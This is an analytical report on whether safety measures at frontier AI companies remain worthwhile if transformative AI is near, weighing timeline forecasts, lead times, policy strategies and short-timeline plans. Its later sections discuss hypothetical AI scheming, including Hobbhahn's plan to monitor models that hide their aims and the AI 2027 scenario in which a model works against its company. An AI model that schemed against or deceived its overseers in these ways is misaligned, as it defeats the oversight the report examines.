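# Do safety measures at frontier AI companies matter if transformative AI is near?

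## The measures, and what it means for transformative AI to be near

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and publish results, guard the models against theft, vet the staff who work on them and fund research on making them safe. Some laws now require some of these measures. Their value depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives. If AI systems could take over AI research within two years, should a company still spend staff time on a better model card, or should a legislature still work on a rule about background checks?

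After the midterm elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed what the incoming Congress might pass over or around a presidential veto. His list includes requiring companies to secure their models against theft before they train stronger ones, protecting whistleblowers, mandating incident reports, and funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. He considers all of these measures progress but thinks they are too little, because he believes AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

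### The four measures

A model card is a published document describing what a model can do, how its maker tested it and what its risks are. Laboratories call the long form a system card. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Together they are meant to keep a company from releasing a model that nobody has checked for dangers, and to give outsiders something to check. Company staff write them, sometimes drawing on tests by outside evaluators such as METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, or the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

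Security protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove the restrictions its maker put on it. The companies' security teams do this work. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection from SL1 to SL5 by how strong an attacker it can withstand, with SL5 meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

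In personnel vetting, an employer checks people before and during their access to sensitive models, code or secrets. The aim is to guard against insiders who steal, leak or sabotage. Their legitimate access already puts them past most defences against outsiders.

Safety funding pays for researchers and computing power to make models behave as intended and to detect when they don't. The concern is that a capable system might pursue something nobody asked for or hide what it is doing. Companies fund this research in-house, and governments and donors fund work elsewhere.

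Model cards usually appear when a model goes on sale. Much of the current concern is about internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work before or without public release. The systems now speeding up research at Anthropic are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which lists three whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

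### What is supposed to be near

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Someone with short timelines thinks it will probably arrive within about five years. Most arguments for short timelines rely on automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. A better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and does even more. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

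*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two claims in that story: that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second claim depends on whether gains in capability add enough research labour to produce further gains at an increasing rate, even with a fixed stock of computing hardware. In November 2026, Davidson moved strongly towards the first claim and only moderately towards the second. Even a superintelligent system inside one company would not count as transformative in the sense used here until it reached the rest of the economy. A date for automated AI research is therefore not a date for transformative AI, though people often quote it as one.

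### The forecasts

Forecasters rarely put a date on "transformative AI" as such. Each picks an event that a judge could in principle recognise.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz responds with a somewhat later forecast of his own. Metaculus is a public website that pools its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at prediction. Its figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

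| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
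| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027; he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and school mathematics | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": harder tests, including the assembly of a complicated model car | October 2032 |
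| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. A system could outdo every human team at AI research and still fail the institute's test, which covers law, accounting and all other desk work. But the forecasters also disagree about when AI will reach a given level of ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, yet AI Futures gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the median expert says 2050.

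Some of it also comes from when people answered. The institute's panel replied in April and May 2026, before the autumn's news, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures authors have also changed their forecasts a good deal. Less than three months before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

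People who work on AI safety also disagree about how soon a disaster could happen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster with mass deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The article calls his view an outlier and puts the consensus at a few years rather than a few months.

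### The METR report of November 2026

A single document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), moved many forecasts at once. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

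The estimate rests mainly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models came out too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

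METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of it. This attribution is the weakest part of the report. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May, the median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, and METR thought there were reasons to doubt even that. The two sets of answers cover different models and questions, but a self-rating of twelve is weak evidence of a twelvefold gain. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

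Better evidence may exist, but the public can't see it. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Readers of the AI Futures forecast indirectly do the same, because AI Futures names the METR report as the biggest single influence on its forecast. The November forecasts agree with one another partly because they share this source.

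METR also examined how one of the measures works in practice. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and closely monitor its own AI development before it reaches that point. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When progress is twice as fast, a company can cross its own threshold before it has worked out whether it has done so.

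### Time horizons and their limits

METR also developed the most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress, the time horizon. Researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and time how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons, as of October 2026, of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026.

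These numbers are much less exact than they look. The confidence interval for the Mythos figure runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR can only put an upper bound on a model's ability if the model fails some tasks, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR has publicly warned that the measurement is extremely noisy. A 50% horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, so nobody would leave it to do such work unattended. At an 80% success rate, the Mythos horizon falls to about three hours.

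It is also unclear whether such tasks resemble research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, and it is hard to train for because nobody can score the choice automatically.

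Company records suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those rates are far below what you would expect from a benchmark horizon of 17 hours. Naam bases the sceptical case on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. But he says little about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data and is where METR saw the acceleration. OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks also rose from only 13% in March to 35% in October. The sceptics have good evidence about what agents can do today,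 but weaker evidence about what they will do next year.

### Three answers

The expected date of transformative AI matters to policy, whichever forecast is right. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed an earlier prediction of human-level AI by 2027. He warned that belief in so near a date could justify almost any act of desperation, while ten more years would allow ten years of safety research. Some of his technical evidence is now outdated. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43%, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified scores above 97%. His point about policy still holds. Given the uncertainty, Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it would fail should the crucial events come later.

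People take three broad views of the safety measures. Some think the measures are urgent if transformative AI is near, because a company will enter the critical period with whatever protections it already has. Others think that in that case the measures are too slow or too weak, and that the effort should go into slowing or pausing development, as Wiblin and AI Futures urge. Still others doubt that transformative AI is near, and would judge a model card or a background check by what it does about existing AI systems.

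## The arguments from time, cost and odds

A safety measure helps only if it works before the danger arrives. Its lead time is the time from deciding on it until it works. Comparing the lead time with a forecast of when the danger will arrive gives a first estimate of how much short timelines reduce the measure's value.

### The lead-time calculation

In an illustrative case, one forecaster gives a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, and another gives 12%. A company is considering a security programme that would take five years. The programme has a 30% chance of being ready in time on the first forecast and an 88% chance on the second. If nothing else differs, its expected value is about two thirds lower on the first forecast.

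For the document, we also need to know how the chance of arrival is spread over the five years. The simplest assumption is that the chance of transformative AI arriving in the next month stays the same until it arrives. The probability that it has not arrived after *t* years is then 0.30^(*t*/5) for the first forecaster and 0.88^(*t*/5) for the second.

| Measure | Ready in time, first forecaster | Ready in time, second forecaster |
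|---|---|---|
| Document, three months | 94% | 99% |
| Security programme, five years, started now | 30% | 88% |
| The same programme, started two years from now | 19% | 84% |

Short timelines reduce the document's value by only about 5%. But the table leaves out how much each measure helps once it is in place, so it doesn't show that people with short timelines should write model cards and forget about security. If the finished programme reduces the risk ten times as much as the document does, the first forecaster should still value the programme about three times as highly. The document is worth more to that forecaster only if the finished programme reduces the risk less than about three times as much.

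The table also counts no benefit until the programme is finished, but security work usually provides some protection earlier. If the programme delivered 40% of its protection after two years, the first forecaster could expect 43% of the full benefit instead of 30%.

The last row of the table shows that a two-year delay reduces the programme's benefit by about 4 percentage points for the second forecaster and more than 11 for the first. The first forecaster, who has short timelines, therefore expects less benefit from the programme overall but loses more by delaying it. For someone with short timelines, a measure's slowness is a weak reason to delay it, though it can be a good reason to choose a faster one.

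A single arrival date for transformative AI is a simplification. A company's AI systems could take over its research well before AI transforms the economy. A security programme finished between those two points could still protect the company's model, unless someone had already stolen it.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor use a more general version of the lead-time calculation in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note they describe as rough. For each possible arrival date, they ask how likely it is and how much good a given strategy would do if that date were correct. They call the second quantity leverage. Short timelines might have more leverage because few people have prepared for them, or less because there is little time to act. The lead-time calculation captures only the effect of having little time.

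Policy proposals seldom include even this much arithmetic. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals for governing frontier AI. It leaves out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen.

### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against the common practice of planning around a single year, usually the median of a forecast, as if it were a deadline. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are individually very unsure.

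Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on later ones. A plan built for the most likely term would therefore have had an almost two in three chance of being wrong about the timing. Those figures are now out of date, but even the most bullish AI Futures forecast from November 2026 leaves a 35% chance that such AI comes after 2027.

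Ord also considers whether he still has time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. He once thought it was too late. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would probably be in time.

He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early arrival, although he admits that he can't see everyone's work. If so, they will neglect work that is slow to produce results, such as building new research fields and training students.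 They will also tailor their plans to today's companies and politicians, who may not be the ones who matter in 2035.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts the broad distribution but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The same reply on the Effective Altruism Forum copy gives as a reason that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. If that is right, a planner who favours early dates loses little if AI comes late.

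Some safety measures will stay useful for longer than others. A company that learns to control access to its weights in 2027 will still know how in 2035, if it still exists. A test written for one generation of models goes out of date quickly, and an emergency plan that relies on a particular official might stop working after an election. Security and staff vetting probably carry over best, because spies and disgruntled employees will be a problem at any level of AI ability.

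Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that two people with identical forecasts should often act differently. Staff at frontier companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. The people who run these safety measures are mostly in the first group. Even if hedging is right for society as a whole, a security engineer at a frontier company has good reason to work as if time were short.

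### Radical optionality

Lead times are also central to an argument about what governments should do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that somebody develops transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
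- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, because they have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

They conclude that governments should build up information, authority and expertise now, and avoid heavy rules until they know which are necessary. Doing nothing would leave governments to improvise in a crisis, which could produce harsh and incompetent regulation. Regulating heavily now would mean guessing, and laws are hard to change once passed. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as a cautionary example. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system.

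Most of their recommendations are similar to the measures this report covers. They want companies to publish their safety policies and to report more sensitive facts privately to the government, with independent auditors checking both the policies and whether the companies follow them. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and more public money for testing models. To protect model weights, they propose detailed voluntary standards that the government could make a condition of its grants and contracts. Their top priority is hiring. They note that the UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart gets, and they think even the UK's funding is far too little.

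The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They argue that even if the money for a given measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost many times over. This reasoning works for money, since even a large testing agency is cheap by government standards, but it is much weaker for political capital, which they also want governments to spend almost without limit. A legislature that spends a session on whistleblower protection may have no time left for security, and the same few hundred experts can't staff every new office. Knowing that a measure has a 5% chance of success doesn't help a government choose between measures that compete for the same people.

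In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discussed worries that the strategy is convenient for industry and that it needs political will that may not exist.

The first worry is that companies get light duties now, while the heavy ones wait for a later date that may never come. OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea of an earlier federal reporting rule, which by Winter and Bullock's estimate would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. But a policy that suits companies can still be good. Winter and Bullock don't trust companies to regulate themselves, because companies put their shareholders first and no industry body can force a defector to comply. Bullock (2026) adds that people who want strict rules immediately should still prefer this strategy to the status quo. That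 holds only if the light rules don't make strict ones less likely.

On political will, Winter and Bullock reply that their proposals are at least more realistic than the alternatives. They saw no realistic chance in the near future of a treaty banning frontier development or a moratorium on data centres, whereas California and New York had already passed transparency laws. The comparison was fair in April 2026, but it doesn't show that governments will build the expertise the strategy depends on. Winter and Bullock themselves report that the federal government abandoned the reporting rule and that nobody expected the main Senate bill on testing models to pass.

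A reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's shorter version of the argument, raised a related problem. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader doubted that an agency under such political control could build up an expert staff, which it would need in order to use its legal authority and budget.

Another reader pointed out that optionality depends on knowing when to act, since an option is of little use if it is exercised too late or never. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, which would help, but they don't say what that event should be for frontier AI as a whole. If AI systems might take over AI research in 2027, someone has to specify it soon.

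If timelines are short, the fourth assumption also counts against the strategy. If oversight takes years to build and the critical period is a year away, much of the strategy will come too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent. Even then, the reporting duty in their programme can produce information within months of becoming law, while the corps of government experts would take longer to build. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore start with the reporting duty and borrow experts from outside government.

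### Could the measures do harm?

People who favour stronger action sometimes accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They worry that a company's safety measures make it look safer than it is, so the public relaxes, talented people join the company with a clear conscience, and legislators see less need for binding rules. A measure could then reduce risk a little directly but increase it overall by taking the place of something better.

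Suppose, for illustration, that a package of voluntary measures lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a binding law would lower it by 20. The voluntary package does net harm if it reduces the chance of the law by more than five percentage points. That isn't a big shift, so showing that the measures do some good isn't enough to dismiss the worry.

If the binding law could not take effect before the danger arrives, the voluntary package would displace nothing useful, and its one point of protection is a clear gain. The worry is more serious when the stronger action would be quick, such as an emergency order to halt a training run. People therefore have the most reason to object to weaker measures if they think a pause is both necessary and achievable, and little reason if they think it is unachievable.

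*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a version of this that goes beyond public relations. It argues that companies deploy technologies that appear to protect people and also steer oversight towards voluntary standards the industry controls. Presenting these technologies as protection makes them look legitimate and hides their use as a way around regulation. This plausibly explains how companies benefit, and why they might offer a technical fix just as a regulator is deciding what to require. But a company that wants to weaken regulation may fail, and the calculation depends on how much less likely the law becomes.

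The opposite view is that weak measures make strong ones possible, because nobody can write a good rule about dangers that only company staff can see. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against postponing transparency and accountability rules for lack of evidence, since governments get the evidence through such rules. The measures also create security teams, outside evaluators and government testing offices, whose staff have the job of noticing problems and know what to ask for. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes this case for the government institutes that test AI. Their founding met much less resistance than binding regulation did, and he expects their recommendations to carry weight when legislators next take up the subject.

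METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence for this view. Anthropic chose to give the evaluators access, and their findings led AI Futures, a group that wants AI development slowed, to change its forecast. Even allowing for the redactions, the evaluation doesn't seem to have reduced pressure for stronger action.

The transparency laws are harder to interpret. According to Winter and Bullock, they require companies to produce documents similar to those the companies already published voluntarily. A supporter can say that voluntary practice helped make the laws possible, while a critic can say that legislators only codified the standard companies had chosen for themselves.

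Distinguishing the two accounts requires watching what happens next. If voluntary measures prepare the way for stronger ones, we would expect legislators to go beyond them in a second round, citing what they learned from the first, such as a failed test in a model card or a gap that an auditor found. If the measures substitute for stronger ones, we would expect requirements to stay near what companies already do, and opponents of new bills to cite existing safety frameworks as the reason not to require more. The best time to check would be just after a disclosure that embarrasses a company. Counting laws isn't enough to distinguish the accounts, because rising public alarm would produce both more voluntary measures and more legislation.

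Researchers could test the first step directly by showing a company's safety framework to only half of a group of voters or legislative staff, then asking everyone how much they support binding rules. If support were several points lower among those who saw the framework, the substitution argument would be much more convincing.

### If AI is a normal technology

All of these arguments give a few companies a central role. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should deal with catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want reducing uncertainty to be a main goal of policy. They think drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse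 if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though important, technology. In slides for a talk on this work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that AI changes the economy slowly because firms have to build products and reorganise their work around them. An attacker can skip those steps, and the paper does not infer from slow economic change that AI is safe. Its view of misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what defenders do to prepare.

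They object that guarding frontier AI relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions on the leading companies therefore provide only a few months' delay, which one breakthrough in cheap training could eliminate. They would rather put the effort into finding security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA, because these defences work wherever an attack comes from. Their favourite precedent is software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. It has worked for years on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download it, it became a core tool for defenders.

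If they are right, protecting model weights is worth less than it seems, because a thief gains only a few months. Model cards and audits are more valuable, since defenders need to know what is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They also consider voluntary agreements to test models before release a fairly mild form of government intervention, and say these could give defenders more time.

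Their case depends heavily on how much a lead of a few months matters. If progress continues at an ordinary pace, the advantage from stealing a frontier model soon disappears. But if AI systems are speeding up AI research, a few months' lead could mean a large jump in ability, and a stolen model could help its new owner make the next one. Their examples in this essay also all involve people misusing AI, and a defense such as hardening a hospital's computers does little about a model that deceives the company that built it.

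Resilience also takes a long time to build. A handful of companies could tighten access to their weights faster than thousands of hospitals and utilities could replace old systems, so by the lead-time calculation resilience is one of the measures that short timelines hurt most. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain that governments have done so little of it because many agencies have to cooperate and legislators have to find the money, and the US federal government is bad at both. It still makes sense to start early, as it does with a long security programme.

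You don't have to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI to value resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026, RAND) argues that countries that handle accidents and disruption well will get more out of AI in the long run. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035 but mistaken about how deeply AI may change human life. A government that agreed with her could still fund resilience measures such as hospital security.

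### When forecasts fail

Advocates who justify safety measures by citing a date for transformative AI risk their credibility. Ord observes that forecasters may give a year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027*, a scenario meant as an illustration, as a firm prediction.

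Leicht describes a case in which this had already happened. Advocates used the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons to make AI risk vivid to policymakers. They usually hedged their claims, but the hedges were dropped in short meetings and press coverage. When evidence then suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had relied on that danger lost credibility. He also points out that rules against future dangers impose burdens immediately, while their benefits become visible late, if at all, so opponents can organise easily.

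He advises building institutions first and saving the political fights until the dangers are more tangible. He concedes that this is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters beforehand. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 could reasonably decide that the loss of credibility is worth risking.

The risk is much smaller for some measures than for others. A company can justify background checks by the spies and thieves it faces today. That argument would still hold if 2027 passed without transformative AI, but the argument for halting development next year might not.

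## Plans and scenarios written for short timelines

Some people who expect transformative AI within a few years have written plans for the companies and governments involved. Others have written scenarios, which are dated stories of how events could unfold. Many of these writers emphasize protecting model weights, because they see a lead over rivals as time that a company could spend on safety.

### What a scenario can test

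Writing a scenario tests whether a plan is coherent. The writer has to decide who acts, when and with what resources, which exposes problems such as a two-year security upgrade that the plan needs within six months. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the method.

A scenario can't show how likely its events are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people for *AI 2027* (2025), but they still thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in their story. One of them later explained that they had thought China was about equally likely to steal one model or several.

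A related problem is that some plans work only if many conditions all hold. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and calls that plan the best from any frontier company. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. A plan that includes alternatives can still work when one condition fails.

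### Hobbhahn's plan for a company that won't wait

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a plan for a company that expects to have AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027. He assumed that the company would carry out the plan but accept no more than three months' delay. He also assumed that nobody would stop racing and that there would be no breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

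His modest goal is for one company, or a few, to build such an AI under US government protection, keep it from the public and use it largely for safety research. The AI might then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. Until then, the company has to keep the weights secure and make sure that the AI isn't scheming, that is, hiding its real aims from the people in charge.

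Hobbhahn sorts the work into an essential layer and a lower-priority one. Most of the essential layer is about catching a deceptive AI. Hobbhahn says companies should keep their models reasoning in text that people can read, and run many cheap monitors over both the reasoning and the models' actions. They should also develop safeguards that would hold even if a model were scheming and its written reasoning didn't reveal it. The rest of this layer is research on scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, and security.

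The lower-priority layer contains better training methods, the study of what happens inside models, clearer public explanations of a company's safety reasoning, and a safety-first culture. Hobbhahn thinks it is too risky to rely on solving the fundamental research problems first.

Security therefore remains a priority among the four measures, but the slower kinds of safety research do not. Hobbhahn treats testing a model as essential and explaining the company's reasoning to outsiders as optional, although he still wants companies to publish detailed plans so that others can criticise them. He says little about vetting, but he wants to prevent employees from running large, unmonitored training jobs, which would limit the damage an insider could do even if the company screened no one.

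He doubts that a company could meet all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years, so it would have to choose among them. Some of the protections the company will need when AI takes over its research take years to develop, so it would have to start on them before they feel urgent. He also suggests giving security staff each new model about three months before its public release, so that they can use it to attack the company's own systems and then strengthen them.

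Another writer on AI strategy argued instead, in early 2025, that planners should heavily discount work that takes several years, such as reaching the highest level of security (SL5), and assume that China will be able to steal American models. But security below SL5 can still keep out criminals, even if a determined state steals the weights.

### What the replies add

One reader replied that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and so had left out work that could make the US government more likely to intervene, or better at intervening. The reader pointed out that governments sometimes change course quickly, as the United States did with the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, and said an AI incident or a convincing demonstration could have a similar effect. A plan centred on government would include much more oversight of the companies, limits on the race between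 them and major improvements in security.

This objection holds even if we accept Hobbhahn's goal. That goal includes government protection for the leading project, and a government that hasn't prepared can't provide it at short notice.

Another reader objected to calling so many measures essential, since a company without SL4 security might still get a good outcome, if only by luck. Hobbhahn replied that by "essential" he meant that the risk without these measures would be far higher than he was willing to accept. On that reading, a company that implements only half of his essential layer still reduces risk. A third reader noted that the plan ends with the first well-behaved AI and doesn't cover what to do when someone else steals or reproduces it.

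### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, security improvements come too late to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts 2026 at SL2 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. In January 2027 its new model, Agent-2, triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and shows it to the US government in February. The president adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but Chinese spies and hackers use a staff member's access to steal the weights before the changes can help. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer but doesn't prevent it.

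*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's security supplement, gives the reasoning behind this. It estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year, even with top-priority help from the government. Dean also expected about 2,000 employees to have access to the company's most important research secrets, and guessed that in 2026 up to 1% of them, or about twenty people, would be leaking those secrets to China. He started from the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project, which is weak evidence for a software company.

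The government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models only in May, after the theft. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions, and so do people who sympathise with AI safety, because managers fear they will become whistleblowers. One spy stays in place until August, when wiretaps expose him. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo on signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain. The vetting makes it harder for China to learn the company's secrets, but it also removes some of the people most likely to warn the public.

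In the AI 2027 scenario, outside testing fails because it covers the wrong models. OpenBrain has promised to share models with the UK's testing institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models used in OpenBrain's research. Other evaluators get a week with Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that OpenBrain is about to sell.

### How a theft could reduce safety work

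A company with a lead can slow down to work on safety and still finish first. If a rival steals its best model, the lead shrinks and slowing down becomes riskier.

A commenter in an online discussion of model theft described a possible scenario. A company with weak security builds a model that makes its AI research ten times faster. China steals the model immediately, and the US government secures the company only afterwards. The stolen model speeds up China's research too, so the US races towards far more capable systems. If strong security had been ready earlier, the US would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and could have delayed the most dangerous systems for longer.

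Another participant described a similar case in which Company X has an AI that can do 90% of AI research and needs about eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence. Its rival, Company Y, has a fifth as much computing power.

| | Y has to build its own model | Y has X's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time in which X thinks Y could plausibly reach superintelligence | 17 months | 5 months |
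| Time X needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time X can spend on safety and still expect to finish first | 9 months | None |

The 17 months consist of 12 for Y to build an equivalent model and 5 to get from there to superintelligence. Both figures are cautious from X's point of view. Given Y's limited computing power, X's best estimate would be that Y needs about 40 months even with the stolen weights, but X rushes because it can't rule out 5 months. With reliable information about Y's progress, X could therefore regain much of its time for safety work, even without better security.

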